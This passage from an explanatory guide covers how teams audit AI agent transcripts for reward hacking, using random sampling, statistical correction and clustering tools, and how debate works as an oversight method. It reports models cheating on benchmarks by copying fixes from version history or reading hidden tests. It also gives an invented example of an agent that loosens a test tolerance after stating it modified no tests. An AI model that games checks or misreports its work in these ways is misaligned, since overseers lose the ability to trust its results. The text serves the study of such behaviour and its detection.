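Using a labelling model from another company may reduce the overlap, but two companies' models can still miss the same errors. It is safer to get at least some labels without relying on a model's judgement. These can come from engineers who read the transcript before seeing any automated verdict, or from a script that lists every changed line in the test files. The team can also test the labelling model on planted errors before trusting its labels. A few transcripts with loosened tolerances would have exposed the problem with the labels that favoured checker A.

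## Choosing which originals to read

Planted errors and labelled examples test a checker only on faults that somebody has already thought of. To find other faults, people have to read originals that nothing has flagged. The team with the coding agents can read 500 of its 10,000 transcripts, and what it finds will depend heavily on how it picks them.

### The chance of drawing a fault

The simplest method is to draw transcripts at random. Suppose a fraction p of the transcripts contain a certain fault, and someone who reads a faulty transcript recognises the fault with probability d, the reader's own detection power. Each reading then reveals a fault with probability pd and reveals nothing with probability 1 − pd. The chance that n readings all reveal nothing is (1 − pd)^n, so

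P(at least one fault found) = 1 − (1 − pd)^n

If p is 1%, d is 90% and n is 500, this comes to about 98.9%. The checker's detection power doesn't appear in the formula. Even if the automated checks miss this type of fault every time, the team will almost certainly find an example, as long as 100 runs contain it and the readers can usually recognise it. (The formula treats the draws as independent. Drawing 500 different transcripts from 10,000 does very slightly better.)

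Vets do similar calculations before a country declares itself free of a disease. *Sample Size Estimation in Veterinary Epidemiologic Research* lists formulas for how many animals to test, and all the formulas account for a test that misses some infected animals.

The chance of success falls quickly as faults become rarer. With d still at 90%:

| Runs with the fault, out of 10,000 | Chance of finding at least one in 500 readings |
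|---|---|
| 100 | 98.9% |
| 50 | 89.5% |
| 20 | 59.4% |
| 10 | 36.2% |
| 1 | 4.4% |

The team has a 59% chance of finding the loosened tolerance, which occurs in 20 runs. The chance drops to 39% if readers recognise it only half the time. For a 95% chance of finding a fault that occurs in 10 runs, the team would have to read roughly 3,000 transcripts.

When pd is small, the result depends almost entirely on n times d, so careful reading may not be the best use of the time. An engineer who would spend half an hour reading one transcript could instead skim 20 for 90 seconds each. Skimming finds more faults if its detection power is more than a twentieth that of careful reading, which is probably the case for deleted tests but not for loosened tolerances. But skimming produces poor labels for validating a checker, so the rest of this section assumes careful reading.

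### What finding nothing means

Suppose the team reads 500 random transcripts and finds no hacks. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide to studying the harms of medical treatments, gives the rule of three for this situation. If no events turn up among n people, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for the event's probability is about 3/n. For 500 transcripts, this limit is about 0.6%.

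The 0.6% is a limit on pd, the rate of faults that readers would notice. To get a limit on p, the team has to divide by d. If readers recognise 90% of hacks, up to about 67 of the 10,000 runs (0.67%) could be hacked. If they recognise half, the limit is 120. If they can't recognise a certain type of hack at all, the team learns nothing about that type from finding none. The guide likewise advises checking how thorough the methods for detecting harm were before interpreting a zero.

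Sampling cannot prove that a fault is absent. According to *Review state-of-the-art of output-based methodological approaches for substantiating freedom from infection*, certainty would require testing every individual with a perfect test. A team that finds nothing should therefore report a limit, such as "probably fewer than 67 hacked runs, if our readers catch 90% of them", rather than "no hacking found".

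### Correcting the checker's count

The team also has the checker's verdicts on all 10,000 transcripts. These are plentiful but unreliable, while the human verdicts are reliable but scarce. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, showed how to combine the two. Their method uses the human labels to estimate how far off the automated labels are on average, then subtracts that error from the automated result. For a simple rate, this gives

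estimated rate = flag rate in the batch − (flag rate in the sample − human rate in the sample)

Suppose the checker flags 5.8% of the batch. In a random sample of 500 it flags 28 transcripts, or 5.6%, and the people who read those 500 find 5 hacked runs, or 1.0%. In the sample, the checker's flag rate is too high by 4.6 percentage points. Subtracting 4.6 from 5.8 gives a corrected estimate of 1.2%. (Strictly, the first term is the flag rate among the 9,500 unread transcripts, which is also about 5.8%.)

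The estimate is higher than the 1.0% that people found because flagged transcripts made up a slightly smaller share of the sample than of the whole batch. Under this method, that counts as evidence that the sample also contained slightly too few hacks.

The precision of the 1.2% estimate depends on how often the checker and the readers disagreed. Suppose the checker flagged 4 of the 5 hacked runs in the sample. It would then have missed one hack and raised 24 false alarms, for a total of 25 disagreements. Angelopoulos and colleagues' formula for a 95% confidence interval gives 1.2% plus or minus 2.0 points. The human labels alone give 1.0% plus or minus 0.9 points, so in this case adding 9,500 automated verdicts more than doubles the uncertainty.

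Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, describe this weakness and offer a fix. They multiply the correction by a weight λ, which is close to 1 when the automated labels are accurate and close to 0 when they are useless:

estimated rate = human rate in the sample + λ × (flag rate in the batch − flag rate in the sample)

With λ = 1 this is the original method, and with λ = 0 it ignores the checker. The best weight depends on how closely the two sets of labels vary together. For the team it is about 0.13, which gives an estimate of 1.03% plus or minus 0.83 points. This is only slightly more precise than using the human labels alone. (All of these intervals are rough with only five hacked runs in the sample. An exact calculation from the human labels gives 0.3% to 2.3%.)

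A checker that is useful for finding hacked runs may be nearly useless for counting them when hacks are rare, because false alarms make up most of the count. If the checker's false-alarm rate were 0.1% instead of 5%, the original method would give a margin of error of about half a percentage point, which would otherwise take more than 1,600 human readings.

The method's conditions are easy to break. The 500 transcripts have to be a random sample of the whole batch, not just of the flagged transcripts. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) adds that the predictions must not depend on the data used for the correction. If the team has already used these 500 transcripts to refine its rubric, the correction will probably be too small. The method assumes the human labels are correct, so the 1.2% includes only hacks that the readers recognise.

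Even a team with a very good checker can't let human reading fall to zero. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) proves a version of this for rankings of language models based on human preferences. If the probability of asking people to compare a given pair of models shrinks towards zero, no estimator of that pair's win rate can converge at the usual statistical rate, even with a fixed automated judge. The proof assumes that human preferences are noisy, so it doesn't apply directly to a clear-cut question such as whether an agent deleted a test, but the situation is similar for borderline hacks.

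### Looking for what one group does differently

Reading originals at random is inefficient if the team has some idea where the faults are. The checker's flags offer some guidance, but they lead readers to the kinds of fault the checker can already detect. In *Hodoscope*, Zhong, Saxena and Raghunathan (2026) try to direct readers to suspicious behaviour that nobody has described beforehand. They start from the observation that a model exploiting a loophole often does things that other models on the same benchmark don't.

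Their tool, Hodoscope, needs transcripts from at least two groups, such as two models on the same tasks or one model on two sets of tasks. It works as follows:

1. Software splits each transcript into single actions, such as one command and its output.
2. A language model summarises each action in two short lines, one for what the agent did and one for the apparent reason. It leaves out file names and other details of the particular code base.
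3. Another model turns each summary into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that summaries with similar meanings get similar numbers.
4. Software places the actions on a two-dimensional map, with similar actions close together.
5. For each group, it estimates how densely the group's actions cover each part of the map, then compares the groups.
6. A person looks at the areas where one group stands out, opens some of the actions there and decides whether they are a problem.

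The comparison in step 5 is a subtraction. If there are K groups and f₁(x) is the density of group 1 at point x on the map, the density difference for group 1 is

Δ₁(x) = f₁(x) − [f₂(x) + … + f_K(x)] / (K − 1)

Suppose one model has a density of 0.09 at a point on the map and three others have 0.01, 0.02 and 0. The average of the three is 0.01, so the difference is 0.08 and the map shows that area in red. Where all four models have a density of 0.09, the difference is zero, however bad the behaviour there is.

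For reviewers who prefer a list to a map, the tool suggests an order for reading each group's actions. It starts with the action in the most distinctive area, then favours actions that are both distinctive and far from those already listed, so the reviewer doesn't keep reading similar actions.

### The copied code in Commit0

Commit0 is a benchmark in which most of a software library's code is removed and an agent has to write it again. When Zhong and colleagues compared models on it, the map for MiniMax-M2.5 had a distinctive cluster of commands that read the project's version history. The benchmark's makers had removed the code from the current files but left it in the history, and the agent copied it from there.

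After the maintainers removed the history, MiniMax-M2.5's score fell from 50.0% to 18.8%, and its average running time rose from 376 to 1,404 seconds. Four other models lost about 12.5 points each. All the scores are multiples of a sixteenth, which suggests there were 16 tasks. Those four models therefore probably lost two tasks each, and some of that drop could be luck. Luck is a much weaker explanation for MiniMax-M2.5's drop, especially since its running time nearly quadrupled.

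Zhong and colleagues also used the tool to rediscover two known problems. For the first, they compared GPT-5's behaviour on ImpossibleBench, whose coding tasks agents can pass only by cheating, with its behaviour on the ordinary versions of the tasks. In the second, the model iQuest-Coder-V1 had been tested on the coding benchmark SWE-bench in an outdated setup that exposed the fixes in the version history. In each of the three investigations, the researchers spent at most ten minutes on review and opened at most 12 actions.

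They then measured how many actions a reviewer would have to read, in the suggested order, before reaching the first bad one:

| | Commit0 | ImpossibleBench | SWE-bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad actions, as a share of the group's actions | 17.3% | 1.1% | 3.3% |
| Hodoscope | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| Hodoscope without summaries | 3 | 8 | 31 |
| Random order | 6 | 91 | 29 |

The results for random sampling roughly match the sampling formula, which predicts that a reader needs about 1/p draws to reach the first fault. Hodoscope reduced the reading by a factor of 6 to 23.

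Without the summaries, the tool did no better than random order on SWE-bench. Zhong and colleagues suggest that raw commands cluster on the map by code base, whereas summaries cluster by purpose. Here a report makes faults easier to find than the original does, and it carries little of the usual risk because the reviewer still opens the raw action before judging it. But an action's place on the map depends on its summary. If an agent changes a tolerance and the summary reads "edited a test file to update an expected value", the action will probably land among hundreds of legitimate edits.

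Comparing groups made a large difference only on ImpossibleBench, where the first bad action came at position 4 with the comparison and position 62 without it. When the tool ignored the other groups and favoured whatever the target group did most, the first bad action still came at position 1 on Commit0 and position 4 on SWE-bench.

These positions also somewhat overstate how well the tool works. Zhong and colleagues counted positions only within the group they knew to contain the problem. A team that didn't know which of Commit0's 15 models to suspect would have to read the top of several lists. In the two version-history cases, a fixed rule decided which actions were bad. On SWE-bench, the rule counted any use of `git log` or `git show`, so a reviewer who reached a bad action had only reached one of these commands and still had to realise why it mattered.

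### A judge that saw nothing wrong

An overseer who reads an original may still not realise why it matters. Zhong and colleagues showed Claude Opus 4.6 an action from SWE-bench in which an agent used `git log` to retrieve the correct fix. Asked whether the behaviour was suspicious, the model called it "a routine investigation step". When they described the known exploit and asked again, it immediately recognised the problem.

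This is a single example, and the judge's mistake was understandable, because programmers use `git log` all the time. The command was cheating because the history contained the answer, and the judge lacked that information. But an automated checker will often be in the same position with a new kind of fault, since people can't tell it about a loophole they haven't found.

Once people have found the loophole, they can describe it to the checker, although this can make the checker worse. Zhong and colleagues added six examples of cheating on ImpossibleBench to a monitor's prompt. At a 5% false-alarm rate, GPT-4.1's detection power rose from 36% to 44%, but that of GPT-5.4-mini, a stronger monitor, fell from 86% to 58%. The researchers suspect that the examples made the stronger model focus too narrowly on those patterns. A team that adds a new fault to its checker's instructions should therefore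 retest the checker on the old ones.

The Hodoscope paper acknowledges two other limits. The comparison won't reveal a fault that is equally common in every group, and a fault that appears in only one or two runs may not form a visible cluster. The team would also have to choose which groups to compare. If the same agent did all 10,000 tasks, the team could compare this month's runs with last month's, or runs that passed with runs that failed.

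### Searching a whole collection with an agent

*Detecting Safety Violations Across Many Agent Traces*, by Stein, Brown and colleagues, describes Meerkat, a system that hands more of the search to a model. Meerkat takes a collection of transcripts and a rule in plain language, such as one against cheating on the benchmark. Software first groups similar transcripts into clusters, and those into larger clusters. An AI agent then explores the clusters, passing quickly over those that look harmless and examining the rest more closely. It can compare several transcripts, so it can find a violation that shows only when they are read together. It gives every transcript a score and lists the sets of transcripts that it judges to break the rule.

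Stein and colleagues ran Meerkat on 364 transcripts from the submission that held first place on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of command-line tasks. The submission had a pass rate of 81.8% and combined a language model with a scaffold, the software that runs the model and supplies its instructions. Meerkat found that the scaffold was passing answers to the model in a file of instructions. On two tasks, the file clearly contained the exact answer. For one of these, it included the answer that the grader expected and an explanation that an earlier run had failed.

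Stein and colleagues replaced the result of every run that mentioned the file with that of the next-best submission using the same model. The pass rate fell to 71.7%, and the submission dropped from first place to 14th. Cheating probably doesn't account for the whole drop, because they found exact answers on only two tasks and the file may have given legitimate help on others. Still, the problem was not visible from the leaderboard score alone. A checker built to catch misbehaving models could also easily overlook this kind of cheating, because the developers had supplied the answers.

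On Cybench, Meerkat found cheating in 16 of 464 successful runs (3.4%). Stein and colleagues estimate that this is about four times what earlier audits found. CAISI, for example, estimated that at least 0.3% of its logs contained cheating, but that is a share of all logs, not just successful runs.

*Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, Dawson and colleagues, 2026), a later audit, found far more cheating. It ran 22 models on 23 Cybench tasks and checked every transcript, whether or not the run had succeeded. Cheating occurred in 78 of the 210 successful runs (37.1%) when the models had no instruction against it, and in 11 of 185 (about 6%) when the prompt included a strict warning.

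Kouremetis and colleagues tested different models, gave all of them web search and used a broader definition of cheating, which included looking for the answer in the test environment's files. Their result therefore doesn't show that Meerkat finds only a tenth of the cheating. The effect of the warning alone shows how much the rate depends on the setup. But nobody read the 448 successful runs that Meerkat did not report, so 3.4% is a minimum.

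Auditing every transcript with a model doesn't guarantee a complete count either. Kouremetis and colleagues inspected several hundred transcripts by hand and found that their automated judge did well on short ones but missed signs of cheating in those with more than 100 messages. In one case it missed a search for the answer file around step 200. They added a program that looked for telltale commands and search terms, had the judge reconsider cases where the two disagreed, and gave the unresolved ones to a person.

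### Judging every pass

*Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents*, published in September 2026, is a broader study of 3,810 runs in which agents had passed a benchmark task, from 29 combinations of model and benchmark. The researchers looked for *unearned passes*, in which the agent got full credit without properly solving the task. A program first marked suspicious signs, and language-model judges then read every run, including those with no marks. A second judge challenged each verdict, and a further model settled disagreements.

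They counted a pass as a violation only with evidence that the agent had deliberately exploited the benchmark. On the coding benchmark SWE-Bench Pro, they compared models on tasks that all the models had passed. The share of tasks with a violation rose from 24% for Claude Opus 4.7 to 73% for Claude Fable 5, but was 11% for Fable 5.1 and 0% for GPT-6 Astra. As in Commit0, agents mostly took the solution from the version history.

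These differences may not reflect the models' character. The researchers kept each run's original settings, and some setups may have made the history or the internet easier to reach. A model that stops cheating may also fail the task, which removes that task from the calculation. This explains only a little of the fall between the two Fable models, because on the 36 tasks that both passed, Fable 5 had violations on 67% and Fable 5.1 on 11%. The rise from Opus 4.7 to Fable 5 may be an underestimate, because a task counted if any passing attempt was a violation, and Opus 4.7 had three attempts at each task while Fable 5 had one.

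GPT-6 Astra's 0% is based on 96 tasks, and the upper end of its 95% interval is 3.9%. Four of the 96 passes were unearned, but without clear evidence of intent.

The main lesson for the team is that a fault rate can go out of date as soon as a new model is released. If the rate can go from 24% to 73% and then to 11% within a few releases, last quarter's random sample is weak evidence of how often this quarter's agents fail.

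The team also needs to read new transcripts after it fixes a loophole. In one task, a repair blocked the command that an agent had used to read protected material, so replaying that command no longer worked. But the repair left a copy of the hidden test elsewhere in the environment. When the researchers let agents try the task again, an agent read the copy in one of seven attempts. Replaying the old exploit could not have revealed this because it never used that route.

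### Dividing 500 readings

The team's validated checker flagged 580 transcripts, 85 of them hacked. If readers recognise 90% of the hacks they read, the team will find on average one hack for every eight flagged transcripts it reads, and one for every 111 random ones. If it uses all 500 readings on flagged transcripts, it will find about 66 hacked runs, compared with four or five if it chooses transcripts at random.

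By that measure random reading looks like a waste, but the 66 will nearly all be of types that the checker already recognises. The two approaches are good at different things:

| | Random reading | Targeted reading |
|---|---|---|
| Finds well | Any type of fault that is fairly common and that readers can recognise | Known types of fault, and new ones that are concentrated in one group or cluster |
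| Tends to miss | Rare faults, and patterns visible only across several transcripts | Faults that look ordinary to the checker or are equally common in every group |
| Can estimate the fault rate | Yes | Only with a random sample as well |

Finding a new type of fault is also more useful than finding another example of a familiar one. If an engineer finds one loosened tolerance in a random transcript, the team can write a script that lists every changed threshold in all 10,000 runs. The script will probably find the other 19 hacked runs, plus some legitimate changes to sort out. The team would have found none of these 20 runs by reading more flagged transcripts.

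For a new batch, a sensible division might be to read 300 randomly chosen transcripts and 150 flagged ones, then spend the time that another 50 would take, about 25 hours, exploring differences between groups. This division is a judgement, not a result from any of the studies, and the right numbers depend on what the team most needs to know.

The 300 random readings have about a 93% chance of revealing a type of hack that occurs in 100 runs, and a 42% chance of revealing one that occurs in 20. The team can use the first 100 readings to decide what the checker should look for. It should label the other 200 without seeing the checker's verdicts and keep them for measuring the hacking rate. With 200 labels and a rate of about 1%, the margin of error is around 1.4 percentage points, so a team that has to report a precise rate will need more labels.

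The team can expect to find about 20 hacked runs in the 150 flagged transcripts. That is 46 fewer than if it had read only flagged transcripts, which matters if someone is about to use the work. The team could reduce this loss by discarding all 580 flagged runs unread and repeating those tasks. This would throw away 495 honest runs along with the 85 hacked ones, but computing time is often cheaper than an engineer's time.

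Exploring differences between groups is cheap enough to try on almost any large batch. Zhong and colleagues paid about $35 to process 11,855 actions. At that rate, the team's whole batch would cost roughly $1,500 if its transcripts average 50 actions each. Opening one action takes a minute or two rather than half an hour, so the team can look at several hundred in 25 hours.

It's also better to read the random transcripts before the flagged ones. If the engineers start with the flagged transcripts, they will spend days looking at deleted tests and may then read the random ones with deleted tests in mind. If the random transcripts reveal a new kind of hack, the team should spend some of the remaining hours searching for more of it. If the next batch comes from the same agents on similar tasks, the team can read fewer random transcripts, perhaps 100, and go back to 300 when it changes the model.

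## Letting opposed debaters quote a source the judge cannot read

All the methods so far require the overseer, or someone the overseer trusts, to open at least some of the originals. Sometimes the person deciding can't open any. Suppose one of the team's customers has to accept or reject a piece of work, but isn't allowed to read the agent's transcript because it contains another client's code. The customer could ask for a summary and trust whoever wrote it, or two models could read the transcript and argue opposite cases, quoting short passages that software checks against the file.

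Researchers have mostly studied this arrangement with short stories rather than transcripts. They call it debate with hidden information, and this *hidden-source setting* usually works as follows:

1. The judge receives a question and two possible answers, but not the source.
2. Two debaters read the source, and each argues for one of the answers.
3. The debaters may quote the source. Software searches for the quoted words and marks the quotation as verified if it finds them.
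4. The debaters read each other's arguments and reply.
5. The judge chooses an answer using only what the debaters wrote.

Each debater's goal is to convince the judge, so each has a reason to point out whatever the other leaves out.

### Six pixels of a handwritten digit

In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) introduced the idea of supervising AI systems through debate. They hoped that lying would be harder than refuting a lie, in which case a debater facing a competent opponent would do best by telling the truth. Their first experiment used images of handwritten digits and involved no language or people.

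The judge was a small neural network trained to recognise a digit from a few of its bright pixels. Given six at random, it identified the right digit 59.4% of the time. In the debate, two players saw the whole image, and one claimed the correct digit while the other claimed a false one. They took turns revealing single pixels until the judge had six, and the judge then chose the claim that fitted them better. Both players were search programs that could test thousands of continuations against the judge before each move. The honest player won against every possible false digit on 88.9% of the images. With four pixels, the figures were 48.2% for random pixels and 85.2% for debate.

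The liar had to commit to one false digit at the start. When the liar could instead win by getting the judge to pick any wrong digit, the honest player's success rate with six pixels fell to 74.4%. It also mattered that neither player could fake a pixel. Irving and colleagues point out that two people can't usefully debate how a coin landed if nobody ever reveals the coin.

Most of the successful lies involved an 8 or a 9. For example, the liar could often pass off a 5 as an 8. Irving and colleagues think this happened because players could reveal only bright pixels, so the honest player couldn't show the dark gap where an 8 would have a stroke. Quotations have the same limitation, since a debater can't quote the absence of a line from a transcript.

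"AI Safety via Debate" describes an informal game, played with people, in which two players see a photograph of a cat or a dog and the judge doesn't. The players can say anything, but each can reveal only one pixel. If Alice falsely says that a certain pixel is green, Bob can reveal it and win, so if he leaves her claim unchallenged, the judge can assume that it is true. Similarly, a debater can't prove with a quotation that an agent never reran the original tests, but an opponent could disprove it with one. If the opponent offers no such quotation, the claim is probably true, as long as the opponent is competent and trying to win.

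### People arguing about science fiction

The first clear success with a realistic task came from Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*. They recruited 19 people as debaters and judges, including 12 undergraduates from New York University's debate team. The questions were about science-fiction stories of roughly 5,000 words. Most people got them wrong after 45 seconds with the story, but everyone got them right with unlimited time.

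In each turn, a debater could write 750 characters, of which up to 250 could be quotations. After each round, the judge gave a probability for each answer, then either stopped or paid a small penalty to continue. The judge's score was

score = log₂(p) − 0.05t

where p is the final probability the judge gave to the correct answer and t is the number of times the judge chose to continue. A judge who continued twice and ended 80% sure of the correct answer scored about −0.42, while one who ended 80% sure of the wrong answer scored about −2.42. This rewards judges for reporting how sure they really are.

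Michael and colleagues compared debate with *consultancy*, in which the judge questions a single expert who argues for one answer. The expert had the wrong answer half the time, and the judge didn't know when. Judges were right in 84% of 154 debates and 74% of 96 consultancies. Debates were also shorter and revealed 3.5% of the story on average, compared with 5.8% for consultancies. Judges' scores averaged −0.89 in debates. In consultancies they averaged −1.24, which is worse than the −1 a judge would get by immediately giving each answer 50%.

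In about half of the wrong verdicts on consultancies, a dishonest consultant had kept the key evidence from the judge. An opponent could have supplied it, but in 46% of the wrong verdicts on debates, the honest debater had failed to present important evidence when it was needed. In a third of the wrong debate verdicts, the judge had stopped after one round or immediately after changing sides, so nobody had a chance to answer the argument that decided the case.

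The difference of ten percentage points is only moderately strong evidence. Michael and colleagues didn't assign sessions to debate or consultancy at random. They began collecting debates in February 2023 and added consultancy in June, and the participants changed in between. When GPT-4 replaced the human experts, debate had no advantage, with 78% accuracy compared with 80% for consultancy. GPT-4 debated poorly, often repeating quotations, and was a poor liar as a consultant.

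### Language models with a quotation tool

Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, got better results from language models on the same kind of question. Their strongest debater, GPT-4-Turbo, generated 16 versions of each argument, and a second model kept the one it predicted the judge would find most persuasive. Debates lasted three rounds and at most 900 words. The debaters put quotations between special tags, and software labelled each one verified or unverified. The researchers told the judge to trust only the verified ones.

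The 21 human judges were chosen from 30 recruits based on how often they agreed with each other and how well they explained their verdicts.

| Debaters and judges | Debate | Consultancy | Question and answers only | Judge reads the story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People debating, people judging (Michael and colleagues) | 84% | 74% | about 50% | about 92.5% (estimate) |
| GPT-4 debating, people judging (Michael and colleagues) | 78% | 80% | about 50% | about 92.5% (estimate) |
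| GPT-4-Turbo debating, people judging (Khan and colleagues) | 88% | 78% | 60% | at least 89% (estimate) |
| GPT-4-Turbo debating and judging (Khan and colleagues) | 76% | 54% | 48% | 92.5% |

Letting the human judges question the debaters between rounds didn't improve accuracy. This is convenient for an overseer, who can read a finished debate instead of taking part in it.

Khan and colleagues also tested how much the quotations affected the accuracy of a GPT-4-Turbo judge. The judge was least accurate when debaters could only argue, more accurate when they could argue and quote, and most accurate when they could only quote. Without verified quotations, the debater with the wrong answer could invent a different story, and the judge could not check it. Even with quotations, arguments gave that debater room to mislead.

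### Rewarding debaters for winning

Khan and colleagues found that, in their setting, the judge was right more often when the debaters were more persuasive, because greater persuasiveness helped debaters defend correct answers more than wrong ones. This counts against the concern that training models to win debates might make them better at deceiving judges. With consultants, however, greater persuasiveness made the judge less accurate.

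They made their debaters more persuasive by selecting the best arguments, without further training. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) trained a small model by having it debate copies of itself. Training raised the judge's accuracy by four percentage points and nearly doubled the number of words the debaters quoted. Consultants trained to persuade the same judge didn't improve its accuracy, and they seem to have quoted less.

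The extra accuracy doesn't seem to come from rebuttals. Arnesen and colleagues tried a version of consultancy in which two models argued for opposite answers without seeing each other's arguments, and the judge read both. Accuracy was 75%, compared with 77% for debate and 68% for a single consultant. Debates with only one turn, which left no chance to reply, were as accurate as debates with two. A team with a small budget could start by asking two models for the best evidence on each side and skip the replies. The result may not hold for stronger debaters, because the debaters here were small models and may have been bad at rebuttal.

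In *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization*, Reedi, Gaven and colleagues (2025) evolved written debating strategies over 20 generations. Judges were at least as accurate on new questions when the strategies had been selected for winning as when they had been selected for helping the judge find the right answer. This supports Khan and colleagues' finding, but some of the test sets were tiny, and in one run strategies based on deception had overtaken those based on rational argument by the end. Twenty generations may be too few to show the long-term result.

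### What a verified quote guarantees

A *verified quote* is guaranteed to appear in the source, but it may be false, mean something different in context, be contradicted by a later passage, or have little to do with the question.

One of Arnesen and colleagues' debates was about why a family in a story was travelling through space. One debater said they were going for the money, and quoted the grandfather complaining about relatives waiting to inherit his hundred million dollars. The other replied that this was a personal grievance, and quoted a woman's plans for a large community on a new planet. The first debater answered that her plans were about having children. Both quotations were genuine, so the software could not settle what either showed about the journey's purpose.

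When the source is an agent's transcript, the judge also needs to know who wrote the quoted words. "All tests pass" might be output from the test program or something the agent claimed without running the tests. The software should label each quotation with its position in the transcript and whether it came from the user, the agent or a tool. Michael and colleagues' interface did part of this by listing the quotations in the order they appeared in the story.

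It's probably also better to delete unverified quotations than to label them. Khan and colleagues found that model judges sometimes believed unverified quotations despite clear instructions not to.

### A true quote about the tests

Suppose the customer has to decide whether an agent properly repaired a numerical routine. The transcript has 260 steps. Debater A argues that it did, and quotes the agent:

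> "I have not modified any test files."

The agent wrote this at step 40, when it was true. The software finds the sentence and marks it as verified. Debater B then quotes an edit from step 130:

> "rel_tol = 1e-2  # was 1e-6"

The customer now knows that the agent loosened a tolerance in a test, so the statement from step 40 no longer supports A's case. A might reply that the old tolerance was unnecessarily strict. B can then quote the original task, "Results must be correct to six digits". The customer can reject the work without reading the other 257 steps or knowing much about numerical methods.

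If B overlooks step 130, the customer sees a genuine quotation that nobody has disputed. In the cat-and-dog game, an undisputed claim was good evidence because the opponent would have exposed a lie. Here the same reasoning makes the customer more confident in the wrong answer. Labelling the quotation with its position would help a little, because a customer who sees "step 40 of 260" may ask what happened afterwards.

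A second opponent might help more. If B finds such edits 80% of the time, two opponents who miss them independently would find them 96% of the time. But if both are copies of a model that tends to overlook changes to single numbers, the debate will have the same blind spot as the earlier summariser. Before relying on debate, the team could plant loosened tolerances in some transcripts and count how often B quotes them. Whatever the debaters say, the software could also show the customer a script-generated list of every change to the test files.

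### Whether debate only finds evidence

Critics can reasonably say that these experiments show that debate is good for finding passages, but not that it helps anyone reason about them. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) note in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* that debate's advantage weakens when the judge can see the passage, which suggests that some of the gain comes from retrieving evidence. The other results fit this explanation. Khan and colleagues' model judge was right 92.5% of the time with the full story and 76% with debate, and it did better with quotations alone than with quotations and arguments. Arnesen and colleagues found little benefit from rebuttals.

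Short debates also failed in earlier experiments by Parrish and colleagues on questions from the same collection. Michael and colleagues attribute their success to longer, more flexible and more interactive debates, although Khan and colleagues later did well without interaction. Results are more mixed when nothing is hidden from the judge. Carro and colleagues found gains for human judges but few for weaker models, and Elasky and colleagues found gains for three of five pairs of models.

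Finding the right passage may be most of the job for an overseer who isn't allowed to read the original or has no time to. The customer in the example has an access problem, and B solves it by quoting step 130. The objection matters much more to someone who hopes debate will let a layperson judge work that only specialists understand.

If debate is mainly a search method, though, it should be compared with other search methods. Michael et al. and Khan et al. compared it mainly with a weak alternative, consultants who had to defend a wrong answer half the time. A team would more likely consider asking one model to list the most important passages for and against each answer, and neither comparison shows that debate would do better than this. Debate's likely advantage is that a debater loses if the opponent produces a passage it left out, whereas a single model faces no penalty for the same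 omission.

### Persuasive styles and detective stories

A judge can be swayed by how debaters present evidence, even when both sides have genuine evidence. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues tested this with four detective stories in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (October 2026). Two models argued over which of two suspects was guilty, with three turns each. In some versions, one side argued manipulatively, by repeating an early framing of the case (anchoring), arguing at greater length, or using logical fallacies or impressive jargon, while the other side's speeches stayed the same. Each of the 369 judges read one debate, but not the story, and chose a suspect.

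The manipulative styles shifted verdicts towards the side that used them by 8.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). If half the judges would have chosen a suspect after an ordinary debate, about 59% would choose that suspect when the accuser used one of these styles. The estimates for the four styles ranged from 7.1 to 11.1 points, but none was statistically significant on its own.

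Liu and colleagues showed each manipulated debate to six language models and kept it only if at least one model's verdict moved towards the manipulated side and none moved away. They regenerated any debate that failed this test. The 8.6 points therefore probably overstate the effect of asking a model for jargon or fallacies without testing the result. But a debater trained to win would also keep what works, so the selected debates may imitate such a debater fairly well.

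Liu and colleagues told the debaters not to invent facts, but they don't describe any software that verified quotations for the judge, so their result is hard to apply directly to debates like Khan and colleagues'. Verifying quotes would help against fabricated evidence, but not against jargon, bad logic or sheer length, which a debater can use without misquoting anything.

Overall, the judges did little better than chance. They were right 63% of the time when the side accusing the real culprit spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. Liu and colleagues attribute the difference to speaking order, but the order was fixed within each story, so the two stories in which the truthful side spoke first may have been easier. The stories were also puzzles designed to mislead readers, and the wrong suspect was the innocent character whom readers of the original had found most suspicious.

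Among the people who explained their verdicts, those who focused on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the others. The people who focused on physical evidence may just have been more careful readers. Still, a team could try asking its judges to name the deciding quotation before they give a verdict, which would at least reveal verdicts that rest on no quotation.

### Which runs to debate

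In Khan and colleagues' experiment, each answer was equally likely to be right, whereas only 100 of the team's 10,000 runs are hacked. If the team held a debate about every run, and human judges were right 88% of the time for both hacked and honest runs, the judges would reject 88 hacked runs and 1,188 honest ones, so only about 7% of the rejected runs would be hacked.

Debating only the 580 runs that the validated checker flagged would work much better. Of those runs, 85 were hacked, and at the same accuracy the judges would reject about 75 of them, along with 59 honest runs. A 900-word debate takes about four minutes to read, so reading all 580 would take around 40 hours, compared with 290 hours for the transcripts. These figures assume that results from short stories carry over to transcripts, which is uncertain. The 15 hacked runs that the checker missed would never be debated.

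The judges could also leave a run undecided when they are unsure. In Khan and colleagues' debates without judge interaction, human judges were at least 75% confident on 65% of the questions, and they were right on 94% of those. If the team's judges were that confident as often, about 200 of the 580 runs would remain undecided. The customer could pass these to a reader who is allowed to see the transcripts, which would take about another 100 hours.

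## Reducing a long answer to one step the judge can check

A few quotations settled the debate about the numerical routine, but other claims depend on the whole original. For example, no single line of a ledger shows that the total is wrong, and quoting every line would make the judge read the whole ledger. In the theory behind debate, two parties who know the material handle such claims by narrowing their disagreement step by step, until it concerns something small enough for the judge to look up.

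### A disputed total

Suppose an AI agent adds up a ledger of 1,024 payments and reports a total of $731,900. A second agent, the challenger, disputes this. The judge has the ledger but time to read only one entry. (The figures are invented.) They proceed as follows:

1. The claimant states one total for the first 512 entries and another for the last 512. The judge checks that the two add up to $731,900.
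2. The challenger picks the half-total it disputes.
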